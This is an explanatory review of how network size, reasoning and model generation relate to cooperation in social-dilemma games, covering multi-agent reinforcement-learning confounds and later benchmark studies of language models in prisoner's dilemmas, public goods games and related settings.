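An agent trains on batches, random samples of its stored experience, and the best batch size depends on the size of the network. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with value networks between 256 and 4,096 units wide. Narrow networks learned best from small batches, while wide ones benefited from larger batches. In one set of runs, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that larger batches made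 little difference to 4-layer networks but helped more as depth rose to 64 layers.

Fu and colleagues trace the problem in narrow networks to the training targets, which in Q-learning are estimates based partly on the network's own output. A narrow network can't represent different situations separately, so correcting the value of one also shifts the values of others, and the targets become unreliable. A large batch then does harm because each update fits the bad targets more closely. To check this, they trained a second network only to reproduce the first one's targets. Even a wide second network made large errors on experience held back from training when the first network was narrow, while narrower second networks did quite well when the first was wide.

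A poor batch size slows learning moderately. Batches 8 to 16 times too large raised the amount of experience an agent needed by about 30%, and batches 8 to 16 times too small raised it by about 52%. If the second figure held in Gathering, a badly tuned player would learn only as much in 40 million steps as a well-tuned one learns in 26 million. A small network with a poor batch size might fire less simply because it had not yet learned to aim. Leibo and colleagues describe one set of default settings and no separate tuning for each size, so either network could have been at a disadvantage.

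These figures come from single agents, but the 2017 study shows that a setting other than network size can change the behaviour metric in a multi-agent game. It compared stores of 100,000 and 1 million steps of experience, and agents with the larger store defected less in both games. In Gathering, the larger network increased defection. If a larger network learns best with a larger store, giving each network the store size that suits it best might have reduced the gap in defection between them.

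The control is to tune each size separately, with the same search effort. This takes many runs, because the best settings also depend on one another. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, kept network size constant and varied the number of training updates per step of experience. The more updates an agent made, the smaller its best batch size and learning rate became, and the relationship was regular enough to predict good settings for larger runs from smaller ones. Fu and colleagues added network size to the rule for the best batch size B:

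B ≈ (a / σᵅ) × 1 / (1 + b/Nᵝ)

Here σ is the number of updates per step, N is the network size, and a, b, α and β are constants to fit. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the best batch size rises and then levels off. Because the two factors are separate, a researcher can study each in its own small search. With five widths, eleven batch sizes and four values of σ, the two searches take 99 combinations, compared with 220 for a full search.

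In a social dilemma, the goal of the tuning can also affect how much the players cooperate. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* describes a search through 100 random combinations of settings for the one that gave the players the highest joint reward. Joint reward in a prisoner's dilemma is highest when everyone cooperates, so this search favours settings that produce cooperation. If researchers ran it at only one network size, that size would probably look more cooperative than the others. They can avoid this by tuning for a player's own score in a solo version of the game.

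Researchers in this field often reuse settings. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tuned their players in two social dilemmas and used nearly all the same settings in the others. This is reasonable when every method under comparison gets the same treatment, but it can bias a comparison of network sizes.

### Large networks that train badly

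Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. For a weight in an early layer, the calculation multiplies factors from all the later layers. If each layer passes on 80% of the gradient, three layers pass on about half of it and twelve pass on about 7%, so the early layers of a deep network may hardly learn.

Changing data makes this worse. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify images and periodically reshuffled the labels, so the networks had to relearn them. Shallow and deep networks both learned well when the labels stayed fixed. When the labels were reshuffled, the shallow networks recovered partly and the deep ones did not, and gradients shrank as networks became deeper and wider. Agents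 playing Atari games showed a similar collapse with depth. In a multi-agent game, a partner that is also learning may have much the same effect as reshuffled labels.

In one test on simulated bodies, whether larger networks did better or worse depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. On the same tasks and with the same networks, performance fell with network size under a standard optimiser but rose under one that also accounts for how the gradients change. A researcher who had used only the standard optimiser might have concluded that increasing network size harms performance.

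In the 2017 games, this confound would probably counteract the published trends. A large network that trained badly would have trouble learning the harder behaviour in each game, so it would look more cooperative in Gathering and less cooperative in Wolfpack, the reverse of what Leibo and colleagues found. Their default networks also had only two hidden layers, and the worst gradient problems occur in deep networks. The risk is greater for anyone who extends the comparison to much larger networks, because both trends could reverse at the largest sizes for reasons unrelated to the games.

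A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning. One warning sign is a large share of dormant neurons, units whose output stays close to zero. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained a simulated robot arm on several tasks at once. Their largest networks had the most dormant neurons when trained on ten tasks, but networks of the same sizes had almost none when trained on fifty. Success rates rose with size even in the ten-task case, so dormant neurons alone do not prove that a network has trained badly. Still, a single small game is closer to the ten-task case, and varying the map or the apples' regrowth time during training might help large networks keep learning.

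Multi-agent learners lose plasticity too. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of players on five one-step payoff tables in turn, then returned them to the first. The players' estimates of the payoffs were worse than the first time and did not recover. In a combat game, teams that returned to an earlier task did worse than teams with fresh networks, despite ample training time. The researchers link the problem to units whose weights hardly change relative to their size.

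This evidence bears only indirectly on the 2017 games. The players in these experiments shared one reward, so they faced no social dilemma, and the main experiments did not compare network sizes. Most of the affected units were in a component that combines the players' separate values into one team value, and independent learners have no such component.

The simplest way to check for bad training is to let each network play alone. If larger networks then collect fewer apples than smaller ones, they are training badly, and a better optimiser or shortcut connections between layers may fix it. To test for lost plasticity, researchers can give a trained player a new partner and see whether it adapts as well as an untrained network of the same size.

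### Where learning stops

Most comparisons give every network the same number of training steps. If size affects the speed of learning, the networks will be at different stages when training ends. In their single-agent experiments, Fu and colleagues modelled the amount of experience D that an agent needs to reach a given score as

D ≈ D₀ + (a/σ)ᵅ + (b/N)ᵝ

with constants separate from those in the batch-size rule. D₀ is a minimum that no setting can remove. The last term shrinks as the network size N grows, so larger networks need less experience to reach the same score.

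In Gathering, this could produce a trend on its own. Leibo and colleagues noted that when the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose. Suppose both networks' rates rise steadily to 8 times per 100 steps, but the larger network gets there after 30 million steps and the smaller one after 60 million. At 40 million steps, the larger network fires 8 times and the smaller one about 5. The graph would show the larger network defecting more, although both end up firing at the same rate.

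Some evidence counts against this explanation. In the first Gathering experiment, differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. If differences between network sizes followed the same pattern, a longer run would not have changed the result much. However, Leibo and colleagues do not describe the learning curves for the two sizes.

Rankings can reverse during training in multi-agent games. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* compares three kinds of population in which players choose partners by reputation. A player's reputation depended only on how it punished others in the first kind, only on how it played the dilemma in the second, and on both in the third. The punishment-only populations cooperated most for roughly the first 500 of 2,000 episodes but ended well below the other two. Stopping at episode 400 would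 have ranked them first instead of last.

In another comparison from the same study, some players could see reputations when choosing whether to cooperate. Because they had more to learn, they cooperated less at first than players without this information, but after about 750 episodes they cooperated more. A larger network could also lead to less cooperation early in training and more later, though the study did not test this.

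Researchers can control for training length by training each network size until the behaviour metric stops changing and publishing the whole curve. Altmann and colleagues did something like this when they tried training runs of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 rounds to check that learning had settled. In games with several learners, a flat stretch may be temporary, so at least a few runs should continue well past it. Researchers should also keep the schedule of random actions the same. If they stretch it to fit a longer run, they change how the players explore as well as how long they learn.

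### Two players enlarged at once

When both players get larger networks, each one's behaviour can change for two reasons. Its own network is larger, and so is its partner's. A researcher can separate the two only by testing all four pairings of small and large. The figures below are invented to show what the pairings could reveal:

| Player's network | Partner's network | Gathering: player's shots per 100 steps | Wolfpack: share of joint captures |
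|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 3 | 10% |
| Large | Small | 4 | 10% |
| Small | Large | 6 | 10% |
| Large | Large | 7 | 60% |

An ordinary ablation compares only the first row with the last. In this Gathering example, it would show an increase of 4 shots. Enlarging the player's own network adds 1 of them, whichever partner it has. The other 3 come from facing a larger partner, which might attack more often or be harder to hit.

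In the Wolfpack example, enlarging only one wolf's network achieves nothing because a joint hunt needs two capable hunters. A researcher therefore cannot report a separate effect for each wolf's network. The 2017 metric also gives both wolves in a pair the same score, so to see what each wolf does in a mixed pair, a researcher would have to record which one touched the prey and whether it had waited for the other.

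Researchers can pair a small network with a large one in two ways. They can train the two together from the start, which shows how each affects the other's learning. Or they can train same-size pairs and then swap partners without further training, which shows how trained policies respond to a different opponent. A large player that fires more after a swap is reacting to what it sees on the screen, but one that fires more after mixed training may have learned a different strategy.

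Leibo and colleagues swapped partners in the second way to build their payoff tables. They grouped policies by training environment, but the same procedure would work with policies grouped by network size. They report no results for mixed-size pairs, and none of the other multi-agent experiments discussed here provides any. The objection therefore rests on reasoning alone, and nobody knows how large the partner's effect is.

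Many newer agents have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value, and the size of each can affect performance differently. McLean and colleagues found that shrinking the actor did little harm as long as the critic stayed large, while shrinking the critic reduced performance substantially. Wang and colleagues found the same in some tasks, but the actor's size mattered more in one maze. The 2017 players had only one network each, so this does not affect the original result. Anyone who repeats the experiment with actor-critic players should enlarge the two networks separately as well as together.

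### Few sizes and few runs

Performance can jump suddenly as networks grow. Wang and colleagues often saw this when they trained networks of increasing depth to steer simulated bodies towards a goal. In a maze for a four-legged robot, the jump came at 8 layers, and in a maze for a humanoid it came at 64. Comparing 4 layers with 16 would have shown a large effect in the first maze and missed the jump in the second. The jumps often brought new behaviour. In one task, a humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked there upright.

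These experiments used single agents and varied network depth, not width. But if Gathering and Wolfpack have similar thresholds, a comparison of only two sizes could also miss them.

Too few training runs can also hide a real difference between network sizes. In the invented example of networks learning to aim, 60% of runs with 40 units succeeded and 95% of runs with 160 units did. With three runs of each size, there is about a 28% chance that the larger networks will succeed no more often than the smaller ones. With ten runs of each, the chance falls to about 4%.

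The amount of random variation may also depend on network size. In the multi-agent social dilemma studied in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, confidence intervals were wider for 64-node networks in populations that used direct punishment, with or without a choice of partners. Equal numbers of runs would then give a less precise average for the smaller network. If the standard deviation of its results is twice as large, it needs four times as many runs to reach the same precision.

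The network size in that study was chosen for consistency. Altmann and colleagues chose among 32, 64 and 128 units by weighing performance against computing time, and found that much deeper networks did worse. Both choices are sensible for testing punishments or incentives, but they make it risky to look for a size trend across papers. Each paper uses a network size that worked well with its own method, and the results may leave out sizes at which players failed to learn.

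Researchers would get a better picture by testing at least five sizes, spaced by a constant factor such as two, with ten or more runs at each size. They should also plot every run, not only the average.

### Metrics that mix skill with intent

A player can have a low firing rate because it avoids fights or because it shoots accurately. Suppose that two Gathering players each remove their rival four times in an episode, which takes eight hits. One hits with 80% of its shots and fires 10 times, while the other hits with 20% and fires 40 times. Over 800 steps with both players present, their firing rates are 1.25% and 5%, so the second looks four times as aggressive even though both removed their rivals equally often.

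The rate is also biased in the other direction, because Leibo and colleagues divide the number of shots by only the steps when both players are in the game. A player with good aim removes its rival more often, which leaves fewer of these steps. For example, twenty shots give a rate of 2.5% over 800 such steps but 5% over 400.

If the larger network aimed better, the first bias would make it look less aggressive and the second more aggressive. The published graphs do not show which bias was stronger. Similarly, in Wolfpack, a wolf that tries to join its partner but arrives too late raises the lone-wolf rate as much as one that never tries.

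Altmann and colleagues show how much the choice of metric can matter in a social dilemma with 12 players. Their game, Harvest, is another contest over apples in which players can tag each other. They measured cooperation in four ways:

- Welfare is the total reward of all players.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability is how late in the episode, on average, players collect their apples.
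- Peace is the average number of players not serving a time-out after being tagged.

The researchers judged their own method, DRIVE, more reliable at maintaining cooperation than a rival method, MATE, but MATE produced more peace in three of the four conditions they tested. Measuring only peace would have led to a different conclusion. Peace and firing rate also depend on skill in opposite ways. Players that shoot constantly and always miss score perfectly on peace and very badly on firing.

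Recording shots, hits, removals and rewards separately would reveal many of these cases. If a larger network fires more often but removes its rival no more often, most of its extra shots miss. Researchers also need to test a peaceful player's aim outside the dilemma to find out whether it is *able* to attack.

### More than one stable outcome

In some games, cooperation and defection are both stable, and the players' early behaviour determines which one they reach. The stag hunt is the standard example. Suppose the payoffs are R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3, and a player's partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 4q on average, and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Cooperating earns more when q is above one half.

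Suppose two small networks each cooperate 45% of the time early in training, while two large ones each cooperate 55% of the time because they learned to coordinate slightly sooner. If each player gradually shifts towards the action with the higher payoff, the small pair ends at constant defection and the large pair at constant cooperation, so a temporary gap of ten percentage points becomes a gap of a hundred. Network size affected the outcome here, but a small pair that began at 55% would also have ended at constant cooperation.

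Leibo and colleagues found stag-hunt payoffs in some settings of Wolfpack, so this could have happened there. They did not test different starting points.

Learners in related games have gotten stuck in poor outcomes. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, players that could see reputations and past moves but could not punish or choose partners all ended up defecting. The paper links this result to earlier work in which reputations turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt and learners settled on the worse outcome. None of this work varied both network size and starting point, so the effect on size trends remains hypothetical.

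As a control, researchers could train small and large networks to copy the same cooperative policy, then let them learn freely, and repeat the test with a defecting policy. If both sizes keep the behaviour they started with, size affects only which outcome the players reach first. If large networks abandon cooperation and small ones do not, size affects which outcomes are stable.

Another option is to change the game so that it has only one stable outcome. DRIVE, a method by Altmann and colleagues, does this for the prisoner's dilemma by having players exchange part of their rewards. When one player defects against a cooperator, the exchange in effect swaps their payoffs. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player facing a cooperator then earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, while a player facing a defector earns 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is the only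 equilibrium as long as both players follow the exchange rules, though the proof does not guarantee that learning players will reach it. If small networks still defected more than large ones in this version, differences in learning would be a better explanation than greed, fear or a second stable outcome.

### Confounds and controls

The last column shows how far the evidence comes from multi-agent games.

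| Confound | Symptom | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tuned at one size | The trend changes when batch size or learning rate changes | Tune every size with equal effort, for each player's own score | Link to size shown only in single agents; a larger store of experience reduced defection in both 2017 games |
| Large networks that train badly | Solo scores fall as size rises, or trained players can't adapt to a new partner | Use a better optimiser, shortcut connections and more varied training | Link to size shown only in single agents; loss of plasticity also shown in multi-agent teams |
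| Fixed training budget | Behaviour is still changing when training ends | Train until the curves settle and publish them in full | Link to size shown only in single agents; rankings reversed during training in a multi-agent dilemma |
| Both players enlarged | Behaviour changes when only the partner's size changes | Test all four pairings of small and large | Untested for network size |
| Few sizes and few runs | The trend depends on which sizes or random seeds the researcher picks | Use five or more sizes and at least ten runs of each, and plot every run | Wider variation at 64 nodes than at 128 shown in a multi-agent dilemma; sudden jumps with depth shown only in single agents |
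| Metrics that mix skill with intent | Shots, hits and removals give different trends | Record them separately and test skill outside the dilemma | Disagreement between metrics shown in a multi-agent dilemma, without a size comparison |
| Several stable outcomes | Runs of the same size end at opposite extremes | Start all sizes from the same behaviours, or use a game with one equilibrium | Stag-hunt payoffs found in Wolfpack; the effect of the starting point at different sizes is untested |

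## Do stronger language models cooperate more or less?

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, has about two million times as many parameters as the default player of 2017. Researchers have tested it and dozens of other language models in social dilemmas, and so far no single trend between strength and cooperation holds at this larger scale. Reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in some models from 2024 and 2025 but made little difference in several newer ones. Larger models cooperated more in some families but not in others. Over successive releases, cooperation fell in one line of OpenAI models and rose in a comparable line from Google.

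A "stronger" model may have more parameters, reason step by step before it answers, or be newer. A trend found for one of these differences may not hold for the others.

### Players trained on text

The networks in Gathering and Wolfpack started with random weights and learned only from the rewards in their game. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Many recent models also train on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to work through long chains of reasoning.

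A language model's weights are usually fixed before it plays a social dilemma, and the payoffs are just numbers in a prompt. Whether it tries to maximise its points therefore depends on its earlier training and the instructions in the prompt.

The prompt can greatly affect how often a model cooperates. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when it wasn't told what to aim for. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same payoffs divided by 100, but told GPT-4o to maximise its own points and had it reason before choosing. It then cooperated about half the time.

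Language models also face different difficulties. Answering "Option J" is as easy as answering "Option F", since neither takes aim or coordination, but working out which to choose can be hard. A model trained to be agreeable may pick the generous option by default, and may need several steps of calculation to see that it would score higher by keeping the points. In a game where restraint leads to a higher score later, the calculation could lead it to cooperate instead.

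### Reasoning on or off

Li and Shirado compared four models that answer directly with counterparts from the same developers that reason first. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player keeps 100 points or gives them to its partner, who receives double. Their public goods game has four players and a pool that doubles, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points. The models cooperated in these shares of 100 trials:

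| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 already defected most of the time without reasoning. Only the Claude pair compares the same model with and without reasoning, and its cooperation fell by just four to six percentage points. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each of the other pairs share training data and algorithms because they were released close together, but developers trained the reasoning versions further, which could have changed their behaviour in other ways.

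Li and Shirado also tested the effect of reasoning without changing the model's weights. They asked GPT-4o to write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with 15, and most of the drop came within the first five or six. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by more than half.

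This is better evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, a goal that the prompt had not set. The reasoning may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how well it pursued it. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the test with a stated goal, such as the highest total for the group. With that goal, better reasoning should increase cooperation.

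In a ten-round version, groups of four played the public goods game in every mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of only GPT-4o nearly always cooperated, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on and o1 contributed more, until cooperation settled below 50%. The mixed groups show that part of the difference between the all-GPT-4o and all-o1 groups comes from the partners each model plays with.

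In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60%. Each agent also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

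| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

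The four models without built-in reasoning all contributed more than the reasoning models. But in o3-mini, the one model tested at several reasoning settings, the average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The evidence for this rise is weak because the high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview, while most of the others had five.

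The high setting also shows why an average contribution can mislead. Its agents mostly gave a lot or almost nothing, and despite their contributions they earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment is the likely reason, since each punishment token costs the giver one token and the recipient three.

In more recent tests, reasoning has mattered less. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games:

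- six Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6
- eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4
- six Gemini models, from 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro
- DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 Flash

Across the ten games that Affonso classes as cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3, 36.6% of the time compared with 31.0%. All of these models faced much the same opponents.

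In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. So did Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on written-out reasoning, which could give them the same habits as reasoning models. A simpler explanation is that the researchers told every model to maximise its own points, which in most of these games means defecting. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also narrow, because only one version of Gemini answered without writing out its reasoning. The researchers asked all the others to think step by step.

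### Size within one family

Open models with published parameter counts come closest to a model-size ablation. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten of them:

- Granite 4.1 with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters
- Ministral 3 with 3 billion, Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion and Mistral-Small 3.2 with 24 billion
- Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion
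- Qwen3.5 with 9 and 35 billion

The models played one-round games against each other, with 300 repetitions of each match-up. In chicken, where defecting means driving straight instead of swerving, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model defected in 96% of rounds. The 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Cooperation therefore fell and then recovered as model size increased, so the apparent effect of size depends on which two models are compared.

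The Granite result seems more likely to come from an accident of training or a particular reaction to the prompt than from a new skill that appears at 8 billion parameters and disappears by 30 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model, which dared, earned less than the others, averaging about 70 on a 100-point scale against 87 for both the smaller and the larger version. Repeating the game with several wordings would help to test this explanation, since 300 repetitions of one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt.

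The study mainly measures how many points a model earns, which is not the same as how much it cooperates. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce. Together they earn most if both hold back, but each can gain by producing more than its rival. Model size and performance had a correlation of 0.66 in this game, the highest of the five games. The two Llama models competed aggressively and were among the top earners. Most of the Granite and Mistral models held back and earned less. The larger models may therefore have done better partly by defecting. Customers would benefit from this, because prices stay high when both firms hold back.

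In the stag hunt, the correlation was only 0.12, which is hard to distinguish from zero with ten models from four families. A player in this game does best by cooperating with a reliable partner, so if the game alone determined the direction of the trend, larger models should have done clearly better by cooperating more.

Even within most of these families, the models differ in more than size. The Mistral models come from different releases, as do the Llama models. The larger Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, while the smaller one uses all 9 billion. Only the Granite models differ in size without an obvious change of generation or design.

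Other comparisons within a model family give mixed results. In *The Memory Curse*, the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS kept cooperating in a long prisoner's dilemma, while the 20-billion version mostly defected. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contributed about equally in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In Affonso's games, OpenAI's cheaper models cooperated less within each generation. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 15% of the time and GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6%. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so price is only a rough guide to size.

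Affonso also points to a much larger gap among Anthropic's models. The two versions of the cheaper Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time, and the four Sonnet and Opus models about 70%. But the two groups had different opponents. The Haiku versions were among sixteen mostly cheaper models that played against each other as well as against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The Sonnet and Opus models were among the nine more expensive models that played only against the fixed strategies.

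Affonso's figures on how each model responded to its opponent's last move allow a rough correction for the difference in opponents. Haiku, without thinking, cooperated 68.5% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5.1% after its opponent defected. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 92.8% and 4.5%. Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50%. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did and kept its own response rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. Opus cooperated 68% of the time in those rounds, so the difference in opponents could account for almost half of the gap. The true share is uncertain, because Opus's own cooperation also encouraged some of its opponents to cooperate.

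### Newer against older models

Two lines of cheaper models in Affonso's study allow a fairer comparison across generations because they played the same games with the same prompts against the same pool of opponents.

| Product line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 39% | GPT-5 Mini: 6% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 29% | Gemini 3 Flash: 57% |

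OpenAI's models cooperated less with each generation, while Google's cooperated more. The games did not change, and the newer models were more capable in both lines, so neither the games nor a general increase in capability can explain the difference. The two companies must have trained their models differently. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 Mini reasons before it answers, while the two older Mini models do not, but reasoning had little effect on the other models in this study.

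Affonso describes the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models as 33-fold, but this figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a cheaper tier. Among the Mini models, cooperation fell eightfold. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the defection rate less than doubled, from 50% to 94%.

Neither trend continued smoothly into the companies' larger models. The cooperation rate rose from 23% in GPT-5.3 to 48% in its successor, GPT-5.4, and fell from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are less precise because each model played each fixed strategy only once per game, but both changes are larger than chance would suggest, given the stated margins of error. Forecasts based on the Mini and Flash lines would both have got the direction of change wrong.

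GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also the newest large models in any of these studies. Their developers have since released stronger models, and trends this unstable give little basis for predicting how those would behave in the same games.

Affonso concludes that the company that made a model explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning or generation does. The evidence is a set of averages and ranges for each company. Affonso reports no formal test because there are too few models per company, which is a reasonable decision. Size is especially hard to compare because most of these models' parameter counts are secret.

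In the published rates, the provider accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation among the 25 models. But sorting the same models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, and for 40% or more over one time in ten. Four of the six Anthropic models also faced only the fixed strategies, which probably raised that company's average. The opposite trends at OpenAI and Google suggest that the provider may well matter, but these data do not show that it matters more than any other factor.

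### The same models under different rules

CoopEval offers the clearest evidence that the rules of a game can reverse the effect of being good at it. Tewolde and colleagues tested six players in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers then added rules that make it in a selfish player's interest to cooperate.

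One change was to repeat the game, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 points, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 3. In a single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The repeated game lasts five rounds on average. Cooperating throughout with a grim-trigger partner, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, earns an average of 10 points. Defecting from the start earns an average of 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. A player that gets better at maximising its points should therefore defect in the single-round game and cooperate with this partner in the repeated game.

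Another change let players agree on a contract with side payments. For example, a contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector would earn 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point for mutual defection. Cooperation would therefore be the better choice whatever the partner does. A further version let players delegate their decision to a mediator, which might, for example, cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone.

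Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more. They started with an equal mix of the six players and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those with above-average payoffs. On their scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Rules | Average payoff, equal mix | Average payoff after selection |
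|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated game | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

With the same players and selection process, selection for higher payoffs removed the little cooperation there was in the one-shot games and made cooperation almost universal under the other rules. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated most in the one-shot games, where others exploited it, but earned the least with a mediator or with contracts. In some cases it correctly identified delegating to the mediator as the best choice in its written reasoning, but still answered with a random mix of options to "stay unpredictable". That looks more like a competence failure than an unwillingness to cooperate.

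Some rules that make cooperation possible in theory did not work well in practice. When players changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record, the average payoff was only 32%. It was 23% when they also had information about the partner's earlier partners, but both figures are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. Each combination of players and rules was run only three times, so the averages over all four games are more reliable than the result for any single combination.

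Sharing a renewable resource can also favour the more capable player, because players have to work out how much they can harvest without destroying next year's supply. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, put language models in this position. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the smaller models exhausted the resource despite good intentions. A larger model could therefore have conserved more by planning better, even if it was no more generous.

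The number of players matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies for three dilemmas and turn them into code. Half of the prompts called for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one. In their public goods game, the pool doubles, so a player who gives 1 point loses a net 0.5 points in a group of four but 0.97 points in a group of 64.

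Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%), the total payoff in the public goods game ended at 65% in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64. In a game about a shared resource, the figures were 91% and 15%. So the same three models and copying rule could lead to a fairly good outcome or a terrible one, depending on group size.

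No model was the most cooperative in every game. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies kept the total payoff high even when every player had a selfish attitude, while groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. But in the shared-resource game with 64 players, Gemini's strategies reached only about 50% even when everyone had a collective attitude. In the third game, a group avoided disaster if at least half its members contributed, and further contributions were wasted. Groups made up mostly of collective strategies contributed too much, so more cooperation made them worse off.

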